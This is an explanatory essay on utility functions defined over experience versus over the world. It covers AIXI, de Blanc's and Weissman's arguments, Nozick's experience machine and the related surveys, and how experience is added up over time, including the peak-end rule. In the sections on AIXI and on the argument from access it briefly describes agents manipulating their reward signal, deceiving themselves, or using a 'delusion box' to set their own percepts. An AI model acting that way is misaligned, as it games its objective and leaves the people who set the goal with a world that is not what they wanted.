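# Experience-Based Utility Functions and the Problem of Grounding Values in Sensory Features

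## What is a utility function over experience?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a computer program, tries to make that number as high as it can on average. An experience-based utility function takes the agent's experience as its input, which can mean either what its senses deliver or how its conscious states feel. A world-based utility function takes the state or course of the external world as its input, including the parts the agent never perceives. Wanting to feel well fed is an experience-based goal, while wanting there to be no famine is a world-based one.

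Philosophers and economists first defined utility in terms of experience. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) recounts that the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, and that economists kept this usage through the nineteenth century before gradually dropping it. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and a preference can be about anything. For example, a parent can prefer dying to letting a child die. Theorists of artificial agents later faced the same choice, because someone has to decide whether a program's goal concerns the inputs it receives or whatever produces them.

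Outcomes are rarely certain, so an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard one is expected utility:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is an act, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their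 ranking. The scale's starting point and unit don't affect it, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out.

### What reaches the agent and what is out there

Suppose a greenhouse keeper works in a separate office and sees only a thermometer display, which reads "warm" or "cold". The keeper can switch a heater on or off.

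A percept is one unit of sensory input that an agent receives at one moment, so the keeper's percepts are "warm" and "cold". A history is the full sequence of actions and percepts up to some time: heater on, "warm", heater on, "warm", heater off, "cold". The world state is how everything stands at a moment, which here includes the temperature of the beds, the health of the plants and the working order of the thermometer. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), linked states to percepts with what they called a perceptual filtering function. If $x_t$ is the world state at time $t$ and $e_t$ the percept, then

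$$e_t=f(x_t)$$

"Filtering" fits because $f$ usually maps many different states to the same percept. A warm bed with a working thermometer and a cold bed with a thermometer jammed at "warm" both produce "warm".

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. The keeper's might contain plants, air, a heater and a display, while a physicist's would contain molecules. An agent can replace its ontology when it finds a better one. If its goal is stated in terms of the old ontology, it then faces what de Blanc called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

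### Three forms

A sensory utility function depends on percepts alone, whatever caused them. In its simplest form it scores each percept and adds up the scores over a lifetime of $m$ steps:

$$U_{\text{sense}}=\sum_{t=1}^{m}s(e_t)$$

Let $s$ be 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold". If utility is the sum of $s$ over a day's 24 hourly readings, a day with 18 "warm" readings has a utility of 18. The function doesn't have to be a sum. It could be the length of the longest unbroken run of "warm" readings and still be sensory, because the percepts would determine its value.

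A felt-experience utility function depends on how conscious states feel, for example on pleasure minus pain. Write $v(t)$ for moment utility, meaning how good or bad the experience is at the instant $t$, with bad experiences below zero. The total over a stretch of time from 0 to $T$ is the area under that curve:

$$U_{\text{felt}}=\int_{0}^{T}v(t)\,dt$$

Half an hour at +2 followed by ten minutes at −3 comes to 60 − 30 = 30. The height of the curve is the intensity of the feeling and its width is the duration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Bentham thought these two quantities fix the value of an experience. Kahneman and colleagues also defended this way of measuring how good an episode was. Unlike the umbrella problem, it needs a real zero. Adding 1 to every moment would add 40 to a 40-minute episode and 400 to a 400-minute one, which could flip their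 ranking. Kahneman and colleagues put the zero at experiences that are "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", a point they think people can recognise reliably.

A world-based utility function depends on the state of the world, or on the whole course of its states:

$$U_{\text{world}}=W(x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

$W$ might count the hours the plants were warm. Russell and Subramanian used a function of this type and placed it outside the agent. It defines the problem the designer wants solved, and the agent's program may or may not contain a copy of it.

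The sensory and world-based forms are less symmetrical than they look on the page. Because $e_t=f(x_t)$, anyone can rewrite a sensory function as a function of world states, by applying the filter first and scoring the result. The reverse fails. Once $f$ has sent two states to the same percept, no function of percepts can score them differently. In the greenhouse there are four outcomes for any given hour:

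| Plants | Display | Sensory score | World-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | "warm" | 1 | 1 |
| warm | "cold" | 0 | 1 |
| cold | "warm" | 1 | 0 |
| cold | "cold" | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows can occur without anyone tampering with the thermometer, for example if its sensor fails or the sun heats the probe while the beds stay cold.

With a decent thermometer, a keeper acts much the same under either utility function. Suppose the plants have a 0.9 probability of being warm with the heater on and 0.2 with it off, and the display is right 95% of the time. Under the world-based function, the expected utility is 0.9 with the heater on and 0.2 with it off. Under the sensory function, it is 0.86 (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) with the heater on and 0.23 with it off. A keeper with either function would therefore turn the heater on, and an observer who saw only that behaviour could not tell which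 goal the keeper had.

### Signal, feeling and belief

"Experience" can mean the signal a mind receives or how that signal feels, and writers have often confused the two. De Blanc's earlier essay *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) defined a "perception-determined" utility function as one that depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world, then gave pleasure minus pain as the example. But pleasure and pain are not signals from the world, and they do not vary consistently with them.

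Kahneman and colleagues describe several cases in which feeling does not track sensory input. Salt tastes better to a body that is short of sodium, so the same mouthful can feel different on different days. Different inputs can also come to feel the same. A person who keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually reports that both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold. (This case is slightly less clear, because nerves in the skin also adapt, and part of the difference may be gone before any signal reaches the brain.) A memory of a past embarrassment can be unpleasant with no new signal arriving. So a score $s(e_t)$ computed from inputs and a moment utility $v(t)$ are different quantities, even in a creature that has both, and a simple machine may have only the inputs.

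The agent's belief that things are going well is also distinct from the experience itself. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock whenever the toast comes out. The patient gasps and snatches the hand away, so the shock plainly hurts. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, because neither is expected to hurt. Kahneman and colleagues call a belief about how an outcome will feel "predicted utility", to distinguish it from the feeling itself.

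Beliefs about the world can differ from the facts in the same way. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a person wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe they have. A trickster could give them the belief, and the satisfaction it brings, without the climb. The judgement that one's life is going well is also a belief of this sort. The Happier Lives Institute elsewhere sorts mental states into feelings, desires and reasoning, and someone with a toothache may sincerely say on a questionnaire that life is good.

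In the formula for expected utility, the agent's beliefs determine the probabilities, $P_A(o)$, and its values determine the utilities, $U(o)$. A keeper with a world-based goal has to rely on beliefs about the plants, but the utility attaches to the plants being warm, not to the belief that they are warm. Suppose the keeper learns that the display has jammed on "warm". The keeper now believes that the plants are probably cold, and may feel good or bad depending on how much the keeper minds and what else is happening. A sensory utility function still yields 1 for the hour because the signal is still "warm".

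### AIXI, the pure sensory case

The cleanest example of an agent with a sensory goal is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. It is a mathematical definition and not a program that anyone could run in full. AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back a percept in two parts: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent in one line. It is easier to read in two, with $e_t$ standing for the percept $(o_t,r_t)$ and $w$ for the weight that AIXI gives to a whole sequence of percepts:

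$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;w\cdot\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i$$

$$w=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1,\dots,a_m)=(e_1,\dots,e_m)}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The weight $w$, in the second line, is the place to start.

- Each $q$ is a computer program that could be the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and puts out a sequence of percepts. The condition under the sum keeps only those programs whose output matches the percepts in question, including all those the agent has already received.
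- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives short programs more weight than long ones. A 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program. This is a version of Ockham's razor.
- $\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i$, in the first line, is the total reward from now until the last cycle, $m$. It is the agent's entire goal.
- The alternating maxima and sums are a plan for the rest of the agent's life. At each future step AIXI takes the best action available, then averages over the percepts that might follow, then takes the best action given each of those, and so on to the end. $\arg\max$ picks out the action now that starts the best plan.

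Suppose AIXI takes the keeper's place, with a reward of 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold", and has one cycle left. Suppose also that only two programs fit the history so far (real ones would be far longer). A 3-bit program outputs "warm" if the heater is on and "cold" if it is off, and a 5-bit program does the opposite. Switching the heater on scores 1 × 2⁻³ = 0.125, and switching it off scores 1 × 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031, so AIXI switches it on. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that its history contradicts. If more cycles remained, a reading of "cold" after switching the heater on would eliminate the 3-bit program, and AIXI would keep the heater off from then on.

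*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence, in the sense that AIXI collects the most reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It does not collect the most in every environment. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, although Hutter reported that an approximation had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never has to wonder whether something in the game might damage the player.

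AIXI's utility function is defined over sensory inputs, and the definition doesn't require AIXI to feel anything. Hutter left the question of whether AIXI is conscious to philosophers. When he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, he suggested basing its reward partly on the robot's "well-being" (his quotation marks), meaning things like its battery level.

A utility function over experience need not depend on rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions over histories, including those of agents that seek out surprising observations and ignore reward altogether. All of these functions still take as input only the history of interaction between the agent and its environment, not the states of the world.

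AIXI does model the world, and some of the programs $q$ may simulate a greenhouse in detail. But these programs enter the formula only as weights on predicted percepts, so a plant affects the result only as far as it helps to predict the display. A sensory goal depends only on inputs that the agent is sure to have. However, as de Blanc objected, a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that an agent's builders want to see in the world, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal. A world-based goal refers to the plants themselves, so it depends on the agent's theory of what plants and warmth are, which the agent may later have to give up.

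## Must an agent value only its own experiences, and do people?

If agents could value only their own experiences, no agent could have a world-based utility function, so nobody would have to choose between that and an experience-based one. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, de Blanc set out to refute an argument that agents can value only their own experiences. The argument starts from the fact that an agent has access to the world only through its own mind.

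### The argument from access

1. An agent's decision depends only on the state of its mind at the time. If two situations leave its mind in exactly the same state, it will decide the same way in both.
2. So when the agent compares outcomes, it can only compare things that are in its mind.
3. What it has in mind, when it considers an outcome, is the experience it would have if that outcome came about.
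4. So it can only compare anticipated experiences, and its utility function must take its own experience as input.

Step 1 is true. A greenhouse keeper who doesn't know that the display has jammed acts on the display, because the temperature of the beds can affect the decision only through it. The mistake is in step 3, which assumes that thinking about an outcome means imagining one's own experience of it. People think about an outcome by modeling a possible future, which usually includes their own experience but can also include anything else they know how to think about. De Blanc's examples are how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream cones. A utility function can take any of this as its input. The calculation happens in the agent's present mind, but it need not be about the agent's future mind, just as an accountant in Leeds can calculate the profits of a copper mine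 in Zambia.

De Blanc added that preferences about more than the agent's own experiences still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which an agent's choices between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Decision theory therefore gives no reason to prefer goals about experience.

A programmer can make the same mistake in code, as JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, showed. Suppose the programmer wants an agent to improve the world and gives it a function, CalculateUtility, that works out how good the world is from what the agent currently knows. The agent could choose the act after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest number. Or it could predict what each act will do to the world and apply CalculateUtility to those predictions now. Write $U(x)$ for the utility of the actual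 world state $x$, and $\hat U$ for the number the agent will calculate later from whatever it then believes. The two designs are

$$\arg\max_a E[\hat U\mid a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_a E[U(x)\mid a]$$

The values of $U(x)$ and $\hat U$ usually agree, because the agent's beliefs usually match the world. They disagree when an act would deceive the agent. Suppose option A leaves the world at a utility of 2 but makes the agent believe it is at 10, while option B brings the world to 6 and the agent knows it. (Weissman used letters; the numbers are only for illustration.) An agent that maximises $\hat U$ takes option A, because it expects to calculate 10 instead of 6, and the world ends up at 2. An agent that maximises $U(x)$ can see in advance that option A is worth only 2, so it takes option B. Both agents calculate entirely in their own heads. A delusion box, an imagined device that lets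 an agent set its own percepts, would make something like option A always available.

A commenter on de Blanc's essay defended the argument differently. An agent's only evidence about the world is its percepts, so it has to reconstruct the world from them before it can apply a world-based function. The commenter concluded that any world-based function an agent can calculate is really a function of its perceptions. There is something in this. Let $W$ be a world-based utility function and $h$ the agent's history up to the end of its life. Now score each history by the average utility of the worlds it might have come from, going by the agent's present beliefs:

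$$S'(h)=E[W\mid h]$$

For any act $a$, the average of these averages is the overall average, so $E[S'(h)\mid a]=E[W\mid a]$, and an agent that maximised $S'$ would make the same choices as one that maximised $W$. But $S'$ scores a history by what the history indicates about the world. If the agent arranges to deceive itself, that action is part of the history, so the score is low however good the later percepts look. Maximising a function of histories can therefore lead to the same choices as caring about the world, which doesn't help show that agents care only about how their own lives will seem to them.

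### Sacrifice and the two pills

Even if an agent can care about the world, people might not. Psychological egoists believe that everyone's ultimate aim is always their own benefit, and psychological hedonists believe that it is always their own pleasure. The English bishop Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. Getting what one wants is often pleasant, but the pleasure depends on already wanting it, so people who wanted only pleasure would have far fewer pleasures. News of a friend's recovery, for example, wouldn't delight someone who didn't care whether the friend recovered.

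Butler's reply doesn't cover every pleasure, since a warm bath can be pleasant to someone who had no wish for one. It also leaves room for the idea that pleasure creates our desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure determines how all desires form. But a desire that comes from pleasure can still be for something else. Someone may want a friend to recover because they have so enjoyed the friend's company, and the object of that desire is still the friend's recovery.

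Self-sacrifice is hard for egoists to explain. De Blanc imagines one of them insisting that people who die to save others do it because they expect satisfaction in their last moments great enough to outweigh the rest of their lives. He thought this psychologically unrealistic, and some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a person gives up forty years of life at sixteen waking hours a day, or about 840 million seconds, with an average moment utility of +1. To make up for that in five seconds, the satisfaction would have to be nearly 170 million times as intense as an ordinary good moment.

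Another commenter gave a better egoist explanation of self-sacrifice, one that doesn't require an immense final joy. On this account, people say they would die for others because it pleases them now to think of themselves as that sort of person. If the day comes, they go through with it because betraying that self-image would feel worse, at that moment, than dying.

The two-pill case, which also comes from the comments on de Blanc's essay, is a good test of whether people value only their own experiences. A person's best friend is dying, and the person can choose only one of two pills. Pill A will cure the friend, but it will also make him give off a pheromone that permanently convinces the person that he died, and the two will never meet again. If the person swallows pill B instead, the friend will die, but the person will always believe that he recovered and lives far away, and will occasionally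 hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumed that readers would choose pill A, although pill B gives the chooser much better experiences.

Satisfaction at the moment of choice does not explain, on egoist terms, why people choose pill A. If the egoist adds up the chooser's feelings over time, pill B clearly ranks higher, because pill A brings a few moments of feeling noble and then decades of grief. If only the present feeling counts, so that people pick whichever option feels best to contemplate, pill A can rank higher. But the chooser is then satisfied by the thought of the friend being alive at a time when the chooser will believe him dead. The friend's state therefore determines the ranking, and the feeling is just how the chooser's mind registers it. This version also fits any choice, because one can always say that the chosen option felt better to contemplate.

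The two-pill case is a thought experiment, and people may not do what they say they would. Someone else in the same discussion asked whether readers would kill a person for $100 if they would never remember it or find out. Others pointed out that people have good reason to say "no" in public whatever they would really do. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, provides some experimental evidence. Participants made choices on behalf of other people whose beliefs differed from the truth, and about seven in ten thought the facts mattered even when the person affected had them wrong. This group included the 42% who treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believed and the 29% who gave weight to both facts and beliefs. Another 22% treated welfare as entirely a matter of belief.

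### Hedonism and the experience requirement

Someone who chooses pill A does it for the friend, and may well be worse off. Whether they are worse off depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for whatever makes a life good for the person who lives it. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, distinguishes this from whether the life is morally good.

Hedonists about well-being think that only pleasure and pain matter to it in themselves. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, puts the view like this: if two beings felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives, then they were equally well off in every respect. Few philosophers now agree. In a 2020 survey of the profession, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 12.7% of the 967 who answered the question on well-being favoured hedonism or a similar view based on experience.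 Another 18.6% favoured the satisfaction of desires, and 53.2% favoured an "objective list" of goods, such as friendship and knowledge. (They could endorse more than one.)

Bramble thinks the best reason to be a hedonist is the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experiences feel. An insult that never affects a person's experiences, directly or through its consequences, doesn't seem to harm them. A case of Derek Parfit's also gives the principle some support. You meet a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to be cured. You never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes your own life better.

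Bramble has an argument for people who don't share these intuitions. If something could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could benefit them after they died, but nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson both had largely unhappy lives, partly because hardly anyone appreciated their work, and both became enormously famous after they died. If fame were good for people whether or not they experienced it, theirs should have made their unfortunate lives fortunate, and it plainly didn't.

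Bramble admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Posthumous fame might be good for a person, but too slightly to make an unfortunate life fortunate. Bramble sees no principled reason why the benefit should be so small. A critic might answer that it only needs to be smaller than the suffering. Some philosophers also think that the dead can be harmed.

The experience requirement also rules out some mixed views. On one such view, a benefit must include both pleasure and something real, such as actual fame. If a person has both and loses the fame without ever finding out, they have been harmed on this view, although their experience has not changed.

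On the other side, Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, collects several everyday cases from other philosophers, including a person who is happy in a relationship and doesn't know that their partner is unfaithful, and another whose supposed friends secretly despise them. Many people feel that, however pleasant these lives are, something about them is bad for the person living them.

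### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you would think and feel that you were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked, "Should you plug into this machine for life, preprogramming your life's experiences?" In this version, you would come out every two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he asked about entering for the rest of your life without a break. You wouldn't remember having entered, so that knowledge couldn't spoil anything. If you lacked imagination, you could use a library of suggestions drawn from biographies. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy would offer the machine to everyone, so you wouldn't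 need to stay outside to help anyone.

Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. If they do, that is a problem for hedonism and for any other theory on which only experiences are good for a person in themselves, because the machine can supply whichever experiences the theory favours. Hawkins calls such theories "experientialism". Experientialists could accommodate older objections to hedonism more easily. Sigmund Freud, for example, refused painkillers in his final illness because they dulled his thinking. His refusal suggests that pleasure isn't all that matters, but clear thinking is still a conscious state, so an experientialist can value it and the machine could provide it.

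The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends arguing that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it for its own sake. This is more modest than claiming that reality must be valuable because most people value it, which doesn't follow. It therefore matters how many people really do refuse the experience machine, and why.

### What people chose in surveys

Most people asked about Nozick's original experience machine refuse it, as he expected. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. In the PhilPeople survey, 76.9% of 1,642 philosophers said they wouldn't enter and 13.3% said they would.

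Some people refused for reasons that the thought experiment was meant to exclude. Of the students who refused in Weijers's survey, 34% had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told them to set aside. Guido Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of the machine, in a study first published in 2018, and found them only slightly more consistent than laypeople. One philosopher also mentioned family, writing, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." By Löhr's count, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

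Felipe De Brigard suspected a different cause, status quo bias, which is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he published surveys that reversed the choice by asking people whether they would leave the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard gave versions of this scenario to groups of 24 students. When life outside meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. When students were told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

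If people cared a great deal about reality itself, we would expect more of them to leave the machine for the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have, whether it is real or simulated, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the explanation. But the groups were small. The most quoted figure, that only 13% would choose reality, comes from the prison version and represents three people out of 24. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the choice also reverses the status quo bias instead of removing it. Leaving the machine could also mean losing every friend and relative one has known, which is a sensible reason to stay.

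Weijers tried to remove the bias. His students had to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. The survey asked for "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring the effects on anyone else. This time 54.5% chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, which must be right, since 42 out of 77 is exactly 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 is.)

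Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in this scenario than in Nozick's. Weijers also tested the versions in between. Clearing up distractions in the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly added 12 more. So status quo bias seems to be real, but it probably doesn't fully explain why most people reject the machine in Nozick's scenario.

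With 77 people, 54.5% is indistinguishable from an even split (the 95% interval is roughly 43% to 66%), and Weijers concluded that the result neither refutes nor supports theories like hedonism. I find the size of the minority more interesting than which side won. If only experience matters, the machine is clearly better for Boris, and nearly everyone should choose it. Almost half did not choose it, even though much of the bias had been removed and the machine offered a "vastly more enjoyable" life. Some of them may have misimagined the story, as many did with Nozick's version, so the result doesn't prove that they valued reality.

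Rowland suggests that even the people who chose the machine may value reality, but value a large gain in pleasure more. That would also explain why so many more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. To test this, Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally long and equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

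According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this survey is badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this complaint. Only one of the 73 people said in their comments that it made no difference, and most explained that reality mattered in itself. The "freebie problem" is harder to answer. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life, because it contains just as much pleasure plus a 1% chance of something else worth having. Equal-pleasure surveys can therefore show that people give reality some weight, but not how much. The same goes for Eden Lin's version of the argument, which compares two lives with identical experiences, one of them in a machine, and starts from the premise that the real one is higher in welfare. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, ask how anyone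 knows that this premise is true.

Later surveys suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans about a hypothetical offer of a permanent place in a machine that would also supply enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. Another 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whether or not the reader accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept. Real relationships are part of the external world, so a person who stays out of the machine to keep them is still turning down better experiences for something beyond experience.

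People's answers also depend on what they are offered. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) replaced the machine with an "experience pill", and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill makes people feel better without changing how they perceive the world, so they give up much less by taking it. In a 2021 survey at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure and no simulated world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want. However, that question invites a moral judgement about everyone's future, while hedonism about well-being is a theory of what is good for an individual.

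People still seem to give experience considerable weight. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that when laypeople judge whether someone is "happy", is "doing well" or has a "good life", the person's psychological state affects their answers far more than external conditions. That fits Rowland's suggestion that many people value both and put pleasure first.

### What is good for someone and what someone aims at

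Hedonists can also reply that people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. This reply would work even if everyone refused. Hawkins, who isn't an experientialist, gives a personal example. Entering would mean never finding out what happens to the people one loves, and an assurance that they will be fine is little comfort. Hawkins would want to know even if knowing brought no benefit. Experientialism could therefore be the correct account of what is good for people even though they often choose something else.

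Hedonists who use this reply have to accept that people aim at things other than their own experience, so they can't also be psychological hedonists. But they can keep their theory of well-being. If someone gives a friend pill A, they can say that the choice made the giver's own life much worse and achieved exactly what the giver was aiming at.

The same distinction applies to anyone deciding what an agent should aim at. Hedonistic utilitarians think that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, and that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even they would usually have reason to stay out of the machine, because someone outside could persuade two other people to enter and so produce more pleasure overall. Their theory of well-being is entirely about experience,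 but almost all of the experience they want to improve belongs to others. They have to infer it from what they see and hear, much as the keeper infers the warmth of the beds from a display, and can be wrong.

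## How is experience added up over time?

Someone who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain has to add up feelings that vary in strength and duration. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) explains that Bentham thought pleasure came in small units, each a just noticeable improvement in how a person feels for a moment, and would have measured a whole life by counting them. Some doubted that pleasure could be measured in numbers. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) quotes an anonymous reviewer from 1871 who saw no meaning in saying that a beefsteak and a glass of beer give pleasure in a ratio of five to four.

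Ten years later the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an ideal instrument that would trace the level of a person's pleasure as a curve on a moving sheet. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line, which is the integral of moment utility. Kahneman and colleagues later derived this integral from a few simpler conditions on how to rank episodes.

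### Why an integral

Call the curve of moment utility over an episode its profile. Write $p\,\&\,q$ for profile $p$ followed by profile $q$, $p\succ q$ for "$p$ is better overall than $q$", and $p\sim q$ for "$p$ and $q$ are equally good". Kahneman and colleagues proposed three conditions:

1. Neutral time makes no difference. If moment utility is zero throughout $n$, then $p\,\&\,n\sim p\sim n\,\&\,p$.
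2. Raising moment utility at any point never makes an episode worse.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with something better makes the whole better. If $p\succ q$, then $p\,\&\,r\succ q\,\&\,r$ and $r\,\&\,p\succ r\,\&\,q$.

They also assumed that the ranking covers every pair of profiles, contains no cycles, and doesn't change abruptly when moment utility changes very slightly.

To see where the integral comes from, divide a day into $n$ equal slots (at least three) and let moment utility be constant within each, at levels $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Condition 3 means that the best way to fill some of the slots doesn't depend on what is in the others. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that a ranking like this must come from adding up a separate score for each slot:

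$$V_1(x_1)+V_2(x_2)+\dots+V_n(x_n)$$

By condition 1, a pleasant hour followed by neutral time is exactly as good as neutral time followed by the same pleasant hour. Every slot must therefore use the same scoring function, and by condition 2 that function never slopes downwards. As the slots get shorter, the sum becomes an integral:

$$U=\int_0^T g\big(v(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad g(0)=0$$

The function $g$ converts a reported level of feeling into an amount of value. We need it because reports may only put feelings in order, without showing how far apart they are. Durations can supply the missing distances. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives an example in which one minute at a reported −5 is exactly as bad as two minutes at −3. Then $g(-5)$ is twice $g(-3)$, although 5 isn't twice 3. Skyrms and Narens compare this to the way decision theorists measure preferences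 with gambles. An hour with two-thirds of the time at one intensity and one-third at another corresponds to a gamble with those probabilities. On this method, the reviewer's ratio of five to four means that four minutes of the beefsteak are worth five minutes of the beer.

If $g$ is a straight line, we can drop it and integrate the reported numbers directly. Kahneman and colleagues showed that $g$ is a straight line under one further condition, that adding the same amount of moment utility to two profiles for the same length of time never changes which is better. Some philosophers would reject that condition because they think a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad, but they can still use the version with $g$.

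Either way, the result is a ratio scale, like length. The unit is arbitrary but the zero isn't, so it makes sense to call one episode twice as bad as another. The utilities that decision theorists infer from gambles don't allow this, because their zero is arbitrary as well.

### What people remember

Memory doesn't add up pain in this way. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's later rating of an episode, its "remembered utility", is close to the average of its most intense moment and its final moment. They called this the peak-end rule. Suppose one episode is 60 seconds at −8, and another is the same 60 seconds followed by 30 seconds at −4:

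| Episode | Total | Peak | End | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s at −8 | −480 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 60 s at −8, then 30 s at −4 | −600 | −8 | −4 | −6 |

The longer episode contains a quarter more pain, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as less bad.

Kahneman and other colleagues had tested this in 1993 with cold water. In the short trial, participants kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in for 90 seconds, and the experimenters secretly warmed the water to 15°C over the last 30. Half the participants did the short trial first. Everyone then had to choose which trial to repeat. Of 32 people, 22 (69%) chose the long one. Among the 21 whose pain had clearly eased by the end, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat with 37 new people, who didn't have to report their pain during the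 trials, 65% chose the long trial.

Most participants could correctly answer a question about how long the trials had lasted, so they weren't confused about the time. Every participant pulled their hand out as soon as they could, so they didn't want the extra pain either.

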